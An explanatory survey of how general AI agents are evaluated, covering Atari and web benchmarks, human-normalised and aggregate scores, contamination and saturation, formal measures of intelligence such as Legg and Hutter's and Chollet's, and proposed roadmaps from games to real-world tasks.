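# Evaluation environments for general agents: games, virtual worlds and internet tasks as tests of general intelligence

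## Agents, environments and scores

An evaluation environment is a game, simulated world, social setting or computer system in which an AI agent acts and a scoring rule measures how well it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of such environments or tasks, with a common scoring rule, that people use to compare systems. People have used games this way for much of the history of AI, usually one game at a time. A program that beats every human at chess may be unable to do anything else, so its rating measures little beyond skill at chess. A test of general ability needs to run the same agent in many environments, without its developers rebuilding it for each one.

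Much current practice goes back to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, which describes software that connects AI agents to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and made by an independent party to avoid experimenter bias. Atari games meet the last condition because their makers wrote them for human players.

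### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent tracks the state of its task and adapts to feedback. These criteria exclude a single call to a language model and a script that runs the same steps whatever happens.

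In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, picks up swimmers and has to surface before the air runs out. In the 2012 experiments, the agent receives one screen, a grid of 160 by 210 coloured pixels, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. The game then runs for five frames, a twelfth of a second, and the agent receives the next screen and a reward, typically the change in the game's score. This repeats until the game ends or five minutes of play have passed, so one game can take up to 3,600 decisions. The agent starts without knowing that the shape on the screen is a submarine or that it needs air. It has to learn this from the results of its actions, and the consequences of staying down too long come well after the decision to stay.

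The same framework of observations, actions and rewards applies to far more than arcade games. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) thought that seemingly every possible task could fit it. For an agent shopping on a website, the observation is the page and the action is a click or some typing. The reward may come only once, at the end, when a program checks whether the right order is in the shop's database. In this method, called state-based grading, the grader checks the final state of the system and ignores the agent's own account of what it did.

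### What a question-and-answer test leaves out

In a question-and-answer test, nothing the model writes changes what it sees next. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs puzzle and game benchmarks, calls such tests "stateless". In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, he argued that they cannot test planning, exploration, or whether a system can work out the goals of an unfamiliar place. Question-and-answer tests also cannot measure memory, because a question normally comes with everything needed to answer it, or recovery from error, because a wrong answer ends the question. An agent that opens the wrong door in an environment can notice and turn back, and the test records whether it does.

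*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared judging an action with carrying it out, using office-style tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In the static version, the model reads about a proposed action and answers allow, block or defer. In the interactive version, it has to find the charge, verify that it is a duplicate and check the refund conditions before issuing the refund. The team tested three pairings of a model with its operating software on the same cases in both versions. All three scored at least 95% on the static judgement and at most 52% when they had to act.

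Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since the interactive version offers many more ways to fail than a choice among three answers. But in the recorded runs, agents often acted before they had the necessary evidence. Across ten pairings, this happened in 37% to 67% of the runs in which the agent acted. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten pairings carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time. The agents were weak at gathering evidence, which a static question already includes.

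*InteractiveWorld* (2026), by Wang, Wen and colleagues, tests memory and planning in a simulated home, where one model guides a person, played by a second model, through a task. The guide sees what the person sees and gives an instruction, the person acts on it, and the simulator draws the new view. In one task the person is about to leave the house, and the guide has to remember that the fridge and a window were open earlier. The best of twelve models, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 85% of tasks that depended on a single decision, 25% of planning tasks and 20% of tasks that needed step-by-step guidance. Each category has only 20 tasks, and the categories differ in content and length, so this comparison is looser than the one with refunds. Depending on the model, the first error was one of perception or memory in 70% to 86% of failed runs, and early errors tended to spoil later instructions.

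### How environments differ

Two environments can share the loop and still test very different things. The table lists the main features by which they vary.

| Feature | One end | Other end | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Known, as in chess | Hidden, as in a puzzle game without instructions | Hidden rules call for exploration |
| View | Full, as on a chessboard | Partial, as in a first-person maze | A partial view calls for memory |
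| Timing | Turn-based | Real-time, as in *StarCraft* | A slow agent loses ground while it computes |
| Agents | One | Many, as in a shared *Minecraft* task | Other players become part of the problem |
| Content | Fixed, as on an Atari cartridge | Generated by an algorithm for each attempt | A memorised route stops working |
| Goal | Closed, such as finishing a level | Open-ended, such as surviving and building | Success is harder to define and to score |
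| Connection | Sealed, on one machine | Connected to the live internet | Conditions change between runs, and actions can affect outsiders |

These features can occur in any combination. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for instance, describes turn-based games whose rules and objective are hidden. Procedural generation, in which an algorithm creates the levels, makes memorising harder but results less comparable, because two agents may no longer face the same level. A test with a fixed list of tasks is not necessarily static. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a review of benchmark design, describes a benchmark with 50 set web-development tasks in which the agent can revise its work after feedback from a browser.

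### Putting different games on one scale

Raw scores from different games mean little side by side. One game pays out in tens and another in hundreds of thousands. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which places random play at 0 and a human player at 100:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose random play scores 100 points in a game, a person scores 1,100 and the agent scores 600. The agent has covered 500 of the 1,000 points between random and human play, so its normalised score is 50. Many papers write human level as 1.0 instead of 100.

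A normalised score depends heavily on which human provides the reference score. Bellemare and colleagues used the scores of a beginner who had never played Atari games, and said that these did not accurately measure human ability. In *Seaquest* the beginner averaged 156 points, random play 108 and one of the learning agents 665, which gives the agent a normalised score of about 1,160. In *Boxing* the beginner did slightly worse than random play, scoring −2 against −1. The denominator, which is the human score minus the random score, is then negative, so an agent that boxed well would get a large negative score. Later work avoids this by taking the absolute value of that difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does so, and also uses reference scores from professional game testers, a more demanding standard. Bellemare and colleagues also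 pointed out that people bring a lifetime of knowledge to a game and often play without trying to maximise the score, which remains a problem whichever player is chosen.

### From many scores to one

A benchmark with dozens of games needs a summary score, and which agent ranks first can depend on how that score is calculated. Suppose agent A has normalised scores of 200, 10 and 1 on three games, while agent B scores 40 on each. Agent A has the higher mean (about 70, against 40), but agent B has the higher median (40, against 10).

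| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 40 |
| Median | 10 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 13 | 40 |
| Mean with each score capped at 100 | 37 | 40 |

Agent A leads on the arithmetic mean because of one very high score, but trails on every other measure. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root (200 × 10 × 1 = 2,000, whose cube root is about 12.6), so going from 1 to 2 on the worst game helps as much as going from 200 to 400 on the best. That seems closer to what one wants from a measure of general ability. However, a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and negative scores, which any agent that plays worse than random will get, make it meaningless.

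Real results show the same problem as the invented ones. In the 2012 experiments, one of the five learning methods looked much better than the rest on average, entirely because of a single game, *Zaxxon*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points to two algorithms that scored above 5,000 in the game *James Bond*, on a scale where a human gets 100. The median resists such outliers, but it would not change if an agent scored zero on nearly half the games. A developer can also raise the median by tuning an algorithm for the few games near the middle, as *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes.

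Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which pools all runs on all games, discards the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. Papers still report it, including *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The order of well-known algorithms changed when Agarwal's team switched from one summary to another, so the interquartile mean does not settle every ranking. It also discards the worst quarter of results, where a lack of generality may show.

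Scores also depend on chance, because an agent that learns by trial and error turns out somewhat different each time it trains. Published comparisons commonly rest on three to ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. They found that a dependable median took roughly 50 to 100 runs, which is more than most research groups can afford.

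### What else stands behind a score

A language model can act in an environment only through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the agent as the model and harness together, so a score applies to the combination. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark.

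A held-out set consists of test environments that stay secret from the developers of the systems under test. The 2012 Atari experiments used a weaker form of this. The researchers tuned their methods on five games and then ran them on 50 others, chosen largely at random. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the 50. The 50 games had been on public sale for decades, so only the researchers' own discipline kept tuning and testing separate. The agents also practised each test game for 5,000 rounds before scoring began, so the experiment tested whether a learning method would work on new games, but not whether an already trained agent would.

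Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. A model that has read a walkthrough of a game may finish the game without discovering anything. According to *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), fixed question sets become more exposed to contamination as training corpora grow. Famous games are exposed too. In the Scientific American interview, Kamradt mentioned a related problem that keeping training data secret cannot prevent, which is that developers who know a game may build their own insights about it into the agent.

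A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On a test of 100 tasks, scores of 97 and 95 differ by two tasks, which could easily be luck. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical error of their scores, and rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly saturated. Their index measures how close the leading models' scores are to each other, so it can also be high when those scores are all similarly low. The researchers call this stagnation, and better models may end it. Private test data did not seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had any, too few to settle the question.

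Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Scores in the Atari version of *Tennis*, for example, can be a poor measure of skilled play. In the 2012 experiments, a policy of doing nothing outscored every learning agent, because an agent that doesn't play never loses a point. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of their validity, while 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, nearly half used a contested definition. "General intelligence" is also a highly contested term, and formal measures of intelligence start with an attempt to define it.

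## Theory: what a test of general intelligence has to contain

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed dozens of informal definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. Most later theories of how to test general ability either try to fix problems with their formula or argue against it.

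### Universal intelligence

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
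- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The computer on which this program runs is the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

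The weights have to be unequal, because E is infinite and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, the expected answer to a puzzle that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

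Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A is a specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.5. Agent B earns 0.6 in all three and scores 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, slightly more than A. A specialist in the third environment would score only 0.125. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score far less, because chess takes many more than three bits to describe and so has a much smaller weight. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue would rank below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations, since such a learner can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

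### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short in one computer language can be long in another, so the weights depend on the reference machine. If a second machine describes environment 2 in one bit and environment 1 in two, their weights swap. Agent C in the table earns 0.4 in environment 1, 0.9 in environment 2 and nothing in environment 3.

| Agent | Rewards in environments 1, 2, 3 | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
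|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.4, 0.9, 0 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

Agent C moves from last place to first, although all three agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence and expected it to be minor for very capable agents. By a theorem, switching machines changes any complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this constant can overturn the whole ranking. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some environment gives no reward, ever, after that action and the maximum reward after any other. A new machine can give this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine, the original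 AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Every other environment keeps a hundredth of its old weight, as if its description had grown by about seven bits.

Leike and Hutter used a related construction to prove that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They called such machines unnatural, but had no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be simple does not solve this problem, because simplicity is itself relative to some machine. A universal intelligence score therefore needs to be reported with its reference machine, much as a normalised game score needs to be reported with the human player used as the baseline.

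### From a definition to a test

Nobody can compute universal intelligence, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, and compared it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians test for a long list of particular ones. If that list were the definition, a patterned sequence built to pass every test would count as random. Similarly, if a fixed benchmark were the definition of intelligence, an agent built only to pass that benchmark would count as intelligent.

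They suggested estimating the score by generating random programs that describe environments and running the agent in each. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and agreed that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) argues that plain sampling of environments would make a poor test. It estimates that the roughly 16 simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Many environments would also fail to distinguish between agents, such as those that give the same reward whatever the agent does. Choosing environments with long descriptions would not guarantee difficulty, because the complicated part may come only after one sequence of actions that almost no agent will try.

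Their alternative is an "anytime" test, which adapts to the level of the agent and which an examiner can stop at any moment, with a more precise score the longer it runs. They wanted it to work for animals, people and machines, however slow or fast. It rests on several repairs to the original measure:

- At every point, the agent must be able to change its reward within a set number of steps. Mistakes can still be irreversible, as they often are in life, but the agent never reaches a state where nothing it does matters.
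- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must expect a total of zero. If all rewards were positive, even a random agent would gain points just by playing longer.
- An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its slowest response over a limited number of steps. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this is computable.

These changes make a test possible in principle, but the environments are still abstract programs and their weights still depend on a reference machine.

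### Games as a computable restriction

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed keeping the structure of universal intelligence but replacing the set of all computable environments with games. Games end, their scores are bounded, most run quickly, and many have scores that distinguish among weak players as well as among strong ones. In this scheme, a program draws games at random from a game description language, in which a short text specifies a whole game. A game's complexity is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, and simpler games come up more often. The examiner can keep adding games as long as time allows.

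The agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game and decides when to switch from a learning phase to a scored phase, after which it cannot go back. Scoring every attempt would give the agent a reason to avoid risky experiments from which it might learn, and scoring improvement would let it gain by playing badly on purpose at the start. The score is the average over completed games in the scored phase, so an agent gains nothing by rushing through thousands of games at random.

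Schaul and colleagues also answered the complaint that simple environments get too much weight. They argued that complex games outnumber simple ones by so much that together they still carry a substantial share. This conflicts with the estimate that the simplest 16 environments carry 95% of the weight. That estimate seems to depend on each extra bit adding half as much weight as the last (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 is about 94%). If the number of environments grows almost as fast as their individual weights shrink, the weight added by each bit falls much more slowly. Either is possible, depending on how the language encodes environments.

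The choice of language has the same effect as the choice of reference machine. Schaul and colleagues noted that describing tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. Since every extra bit halves a game's chance of selection, a sampler using the Stanford language would practically never produce tic-tac-toe.

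They conceded that many randomly drawn games might be trivial or impossible, but expected this to barely affect the ranking, because all agents would pass the trivial games and fail the impossible ones. This holds with unlimited testing. With a few hundred games, of which perhaps ten separate the agents, luck would strongly affect which agent ranks first.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

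Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to any universal scale of intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is general in the way physical fitness is. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot live on Venus. Similarly, people can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. A scale that covers every computable problem would mostly measure performance on problems that no person ever meets. Chollet therefore wanted to compare machines with people on tasks that people can learn.

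He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the contribution of each task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by the value people place on them. Prior knowledge is the share of the task's shortest solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles the training cases. It is zero if that program also passes the test.

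Suppose two systems start with prior knowledge of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, while the second needs 1.9 and scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25. (Experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts the same information again when a slow learner needs it repeated.) A leaderboard that reports only skill would rank them equally.

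High skill at a practised game is weak evidence of intelligence on this view, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of the game into the program, or by letting the program practise until it has met almost every kind of situation. Chollet argued that, with unlimited practice data, even a program that stored a good response for each situation and looked up the nearest match to any new one could master any video game. His main real-world example was OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the team game *Dota 2* and beat top human players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found strategies that beat it reliably.

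Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other things, while a chess program may have none of those abilities.

Chollet argues that new levels of a familiar game do not solve the problem. Developers who have the program that generates the levels can produce as much practice material as they like, so the agent only has to handle levels similar to those it has practised on. He wanted tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, a limit on practice, and an explicit list of the knowledge that the test assumes. The list consists of ideas that infants seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things act on purpose, along with small numbers and basic geometry. He built a set of grid puzzles called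 ARC on these principles, and *ARC-AGI-3* later extended the use of unfamiliar tasks to games.

Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since it also depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet admitted that measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical, and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. This severely limits comparisons between language models and people, because the models were trained on far more text than any person has read. The definition is also disputed. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue on Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet did not present his definition as the only valid one, and thought that skill alone was the right thing to measure when only a particular task matters. For example, a company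 that wants an agent to keep its accounts has little reason to care how much practice the agent had.

### The games that people make for people

If human tasks are the right scope, a test must still specify which tasks to include and how much each counts. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the "Multiverse of Human Games", meaning every game that people could design for other people and that some people would enjoy. It weights each game by how likely people are to create and spread it. An agent would show human-like general intelligence by learning a representative sample of these games as well as a typical person does with the same amount of play.

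One argument for using games to test general intelligence starts with play, which helps people and many other animals learn. On this view, games are small versions of real activities, and cultures pass them on partly because they prepare people for life. Strategy games involve planning a conflict, and role-playing games involve social relationships. If people have made games that use nearly every skill they need, then an agent that can learn every such game must have nearly all of those skills.

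This proposal has two advantages over the earlier ones. Human behaviour supplies the weights, so it needs no reference machine. People also keep inventing games, so the supply of unfamiliar ones does not run out, and an agent that relied on a separate trick for each known game would fail on new ones.

The premise that games are miniatures of life has much less support. Ying and colleagues cite research that associates playing games with better attention, spatial reasoning and control of one's own thinking. These associations suggest that games exercise useful abilities, but they do not show that games as a whole cover what people do outside them. People also design games to entertain and to make money, and both motives limit which parts of life become games.

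Using games as tests leaves out much of human life, which lacks the features that define a game. The game scholar Jesper Juul, whom Schaul and colleagues quote, describes a game as a system of rules with a quantifiable outcome, whose consequences for the player are optional and negotiable. A nurse who looks after a dying patient has no score to maximise. A manager often has to work out what the goal should be before anyone can pursue it. A surgeon cannot restart an operation, and a parent's decisions may take twenty years to show their effects. There are games about hospitals, companies and families, but their designers have already decided what counts as success and have cut the boring parts, which may be where an agent working alone for weeks would lose track of its task.

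A game may not test the ability it seems to require. Chess programs reached champion level through fast search, although researchers in the 1970s had expected them to need general reasoning because human players plan. Testing an agent on many unfamiliar games makes such a shortcut less likely to work, but it cannot measure abilities that games in general do not require.

Chollet was stricter and held that the makers of a benchmark should measure how well success on it predicts success on a range of real tasks. Ying and colleagues argue for such a connection without measuring it. No one knows the true distribution of human games either, so any actual test has to use a substitute. Ying and colleagues' first sample, on a platform called AI GameStore, consists mainly of casual digital games that people learn quickly, and they acknowledge that it covers a small part of the full range of human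 games.

### Where the theories agree and where they conflict

All five proposals require many environments, and all give credit for learning during the test. The score has to come from what the agent achieves, not from a judge's impression, and the range of possible tasks has to be too large for developers to prepare for each one. The proposals differ on which environments belong in the test, how to weight them, and how to treat knowledge and practice.

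| Proposal | Environments | Basis of the weights | Knowledge and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable ones with bounded reward | Short description | Earlier knowledge not counted |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe | Computable ones where actions matter and random play earns zero | Short description, fast response | Earlier knowledge not counted |
| Schaul and colleagues | Games that a description language can express | Short description, fast running | Free practice within a time limit |
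| Chollet | Tasks that people can learn | Value to people | Both lower the score |
| Ying and colleagues | Games that people design for people | Likelihood that people create and spread them | Same amount of play as people |

Researchers also disagree about whether a test of intelligence should account for computing time. Legg and Hutter left it out, arguing that a rat that could reason like a person would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Schaul and colleagues replied that, without a time limit, an agent that would take forever to choose its first move could get a perfect score.

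The disagreement about prior knowledge matters most for current systems. Legg and Hutter would call an agent intelligent even if it looked up its answers in a gigantic table, provided it succeeded across a wide range of environments. Chollet would count that table as prior knowledge, and would score an agent that started with all the answers close to zero. A language model trained on much of the public internet falls somewhere between an agent with such a table and one that is new to the task, and nobody can yet measure where.

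## Proposed stages from games to the real world

Theories of intelligence specify which environments belong in a test, but not the order in which an agent should face them. Several researchers have proposed an order, usually from games or simple simulations to paid work or everyday life. Testing in stages can measure ability cheaply before anyone attempts a more expensive test, and it can limit harm by keeping an agent away from real people and property until its developers understand how it behaves.

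### The 2012 roadmap

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) sets out a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the broad range of human abilities. The path ends with early AI researcher Nils Nilsson's goal of a system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. The table lists the scenarios that come before this goal.

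| Scenario | What the agent does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learns many games, some unknown to its developers, from picture, sound and controller alone | Learning across different games, vision, planning ahead |
| Preschool | Builds with blocks, plays ball, talks and acts out roles, as a robot or in a virtual world | Perception, movement, language and social skills together |
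| Reading | Works through the grade-school reading curriculum and its exams | Linking text to pictures, drawing inferences, judging an author's purpose |
| Stories and scenes | Retells a story as a film, or a film in words | Connecting perception, thought and language |
| School | Attends a real high-school class through an on-screen character | Learning from a textbook, understanding classmates and teachers |
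| Coffee | Makes coffee in a stranger's home | Coordinating many abilities in an unfamiliar place |

Adams and colleagues placed the scenarios on a map with two scales, according to the level of human development each requires. One scale comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose stages run from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture. Video games cover a wide area of the map because they range from *Pong* to three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life*.

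However, they did not claim that an AI has to develop in this order. Some researchers start with perception and movement and others with language and logic, so a fixed order would have favoured one group. The school scenario allows other software, or hidden human helpers, to see and listen for the agent. An agent could therefore do well at school without the physical skills that a robot preschool trains.

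The coffee test goes back to Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, who doubted in a 2007 interview that a robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the 2012 version, the robot knocks at the door of someone who has no connection with its developers, explains why it is there, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice. They also thought cheating would be very hard, because programming the movements for every coffee maker and kitchen in advance would be too expensive. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes two tests that are probably harder, Nilsson's employment test and one in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

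A long list of tasks encourages developers to build what Adams and colleagues called the "big switch statement", a program that recognises each task and runs separate, specialised code for it. To discourage this, they suggested a few dozen related tasks in an environment that developers cannot know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. They also proposed a rough scale, on which an agent that did well on tasks from half of their areas of competence would represent substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be close to the goal. This scale counts every area equally, although the last tenth could take longer than all the rest.

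### From a taught world to the internet

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, made a stronger claim about order. They proposed a text-based world, which they compared to a kindergarten, where a scripted program called the Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards. The agent starts without any language and progresses roughly as follows:

1. It repeats characters and then words.
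2. It gives commands to the simulated world, and earns a reward only if they have the intended effect. An order to move fails if there is a wall in the way.
3. It combines commands into longer tasks. For example, the Teacher has it move and look until an apple appears, and then tells it that this is called finding an apple.
4. It learns to ask for directions and to read ordinary text.
5. It leaves the simulation to work with people and use the internet. In one imagined case, it helps an elderly woman get the daily exercise that her doctor recommended.

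Mikolov and colleagues wrote that the later levels require skills from the earlier ones, and that letting an agent deal with people before it could handle basic problems would be "pointless, and possibly even strongly misleading". They also had a practical reason to start with a small artificial world. Learning methods of the time could not store and combine skills, and researchers could expose this weakness in such a world with little computing, using tasks that were guaranteed to have solutions. Starting with video would have required far more computing and made success harder to define.

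An agent's score would be the number of new tasks it completed in a fixed time. Some tasks, such as buying and selling goods or following a Teacher who speaks a new language, would differ considerably from anything the agent's developers had seen.

*CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) provides software for tests of this kind. The agent receives and sends one bit at a time, and its tasks come in levels like those of a video game. On the first level it might get the pattern AB and have to confirm that the string ABAB fits. Later levels offer alternatives (AB or CD), require several patterns in one string (AB and CF), or forbid a pattern. On the last level the agent has to write a string that fits the description itself.

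An agent that cannot check a string against one pattern can hardly check it against two, so the order of these early levels is almost logically necessary. Moving from the kindergarten to the internet has no similar logical basis. It rests on a prediction that machines must master a toy world before they can help people, which could be wrong. Mikolov and colleagues admitted that a simulation might exaggerate the importance of arbitrary features, and left it to experiments to show when an agent was ready to leave. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), the roadmap describes a full training environment but lacks concrete suggestions for some other critical elements of the machine.

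### Universe

OpenAI's *Universe*, released in December 2016, took almost the opposite approach. It put games, browser tasks and ordinary software behind one interface, without a fixed order. The agent saw the pixels of a computer screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could attempt anything a person can do on a computer. Baroni and colleagues had platforms like this in mind when they warned that pooling existing applications would produce a "ragtag collection of benchmarks" with no clear goal.

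The first release contained about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games, and only about a hundred of those games had a working reward signal. It also included Atari games and 80 short browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI saw these tasks as preparation for full websites. It had also begun work on more realistic tasks, such as searching for a flight, and used recorded copies of the sites so that agents would not book real flights.

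OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Agents at the time usually started each task from nothing and needed tens of millions of attempts. But the results at launch came from agents that each practised one task. After an hour of training, an agent scored +17 at *Pong*, on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. The game ran at four times its normal speed, though, so the comparison reflects reaction time more than skill. Some browser tasks were too hard to learn by trial and error, so agents solved them by imitating recordings of people.

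When OpenAI launched Universe, it promised to release a benchmark for transfer between tasks within weeks. Its later work on transfer was narrower. The *Retro Contest* (2018) tested learning algorithms on unseen levels of video games, beginning with 30 Sega Genesis games. *Gym Retro* (2018) extended the collection to more than 1,000 games, for research on transfer between games with similar ideas but different graphics. OpenAI then retired the Universe code and directed its users to the Retro library. Universe's browser tasks had more lasting influence, because later web benchmarks built on them.

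Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's web agents, said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always doubted games would lead to AGI. He had wanted something more like an accountant, but he now thought his web agent had come "extremely early". In Zvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the common mistake was to aim at agents before large language models had provided the groundwork. If so, Universe's agents lacked the training on text that office work required, and more games would not have helped. This is one participant's view in hindsight, but it conflicts with any plan that puts games first.

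### Any game, then money

*Stages* (alexei, 2017), a note of a few lines on the collaborative website Arbital, suggested two stages six weeks after the launch of Universe. The first is games, where progress is measured by how many games one AI can play, not how many games have their own specialised program. The second is making money by trading stocks. An AGI much better than everyone else could earn a lot, and very fast if it learned to predict other automated traders. The note does not explain why games come first.

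It then considers an AI that can play any game, and says that at least one of the following must be true:

- Current methods will produce AGI as soon as they produce such an AI.
- Current methods cannot produce such an AI.
- Such an AI would not be an AGI.

These three options cover every case, because an AI that can play any game either is or is not within reach of current methods, and either does or does not have general intelligence. The second and third can both be true. An agent that learned unfamiliar games as well as people do, but could not learn a job, would be evidence for the third. If agents kept failing at unfamiliar games, that would support the second, though a new method could change that.

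Whether the last option is plausible largely depends on what "any game" means. If it means any Atari game, the option is very plausible. If it includes a detailed simulation of an accountant's job, with difficult clients and missing receipts, then an AI that can play any game can do most of an accountant's work, and the option is hard to defend.

Trading is also a doubtful measure of general ability. Profits depend on luck and on how much money the trader starts with, and specialised programs already trade successfully. Unlike playing a game, trading can cost other people money.

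The history of AI gives the last option some support, since chess, Go and *StarCraft* all produced specialists. A neural network learns what its training rewards, and a reward for winning at Go does not favour a network that could also learn chemistry. Some researchers therefore argue that few environments may push an agent towards general intelligence, so suitable ones could become a bottleneck. Human evolution is weak evidence against this, because any species intelligent enough to ask the question must have evolved in a suitable environment, however rare such environments are.

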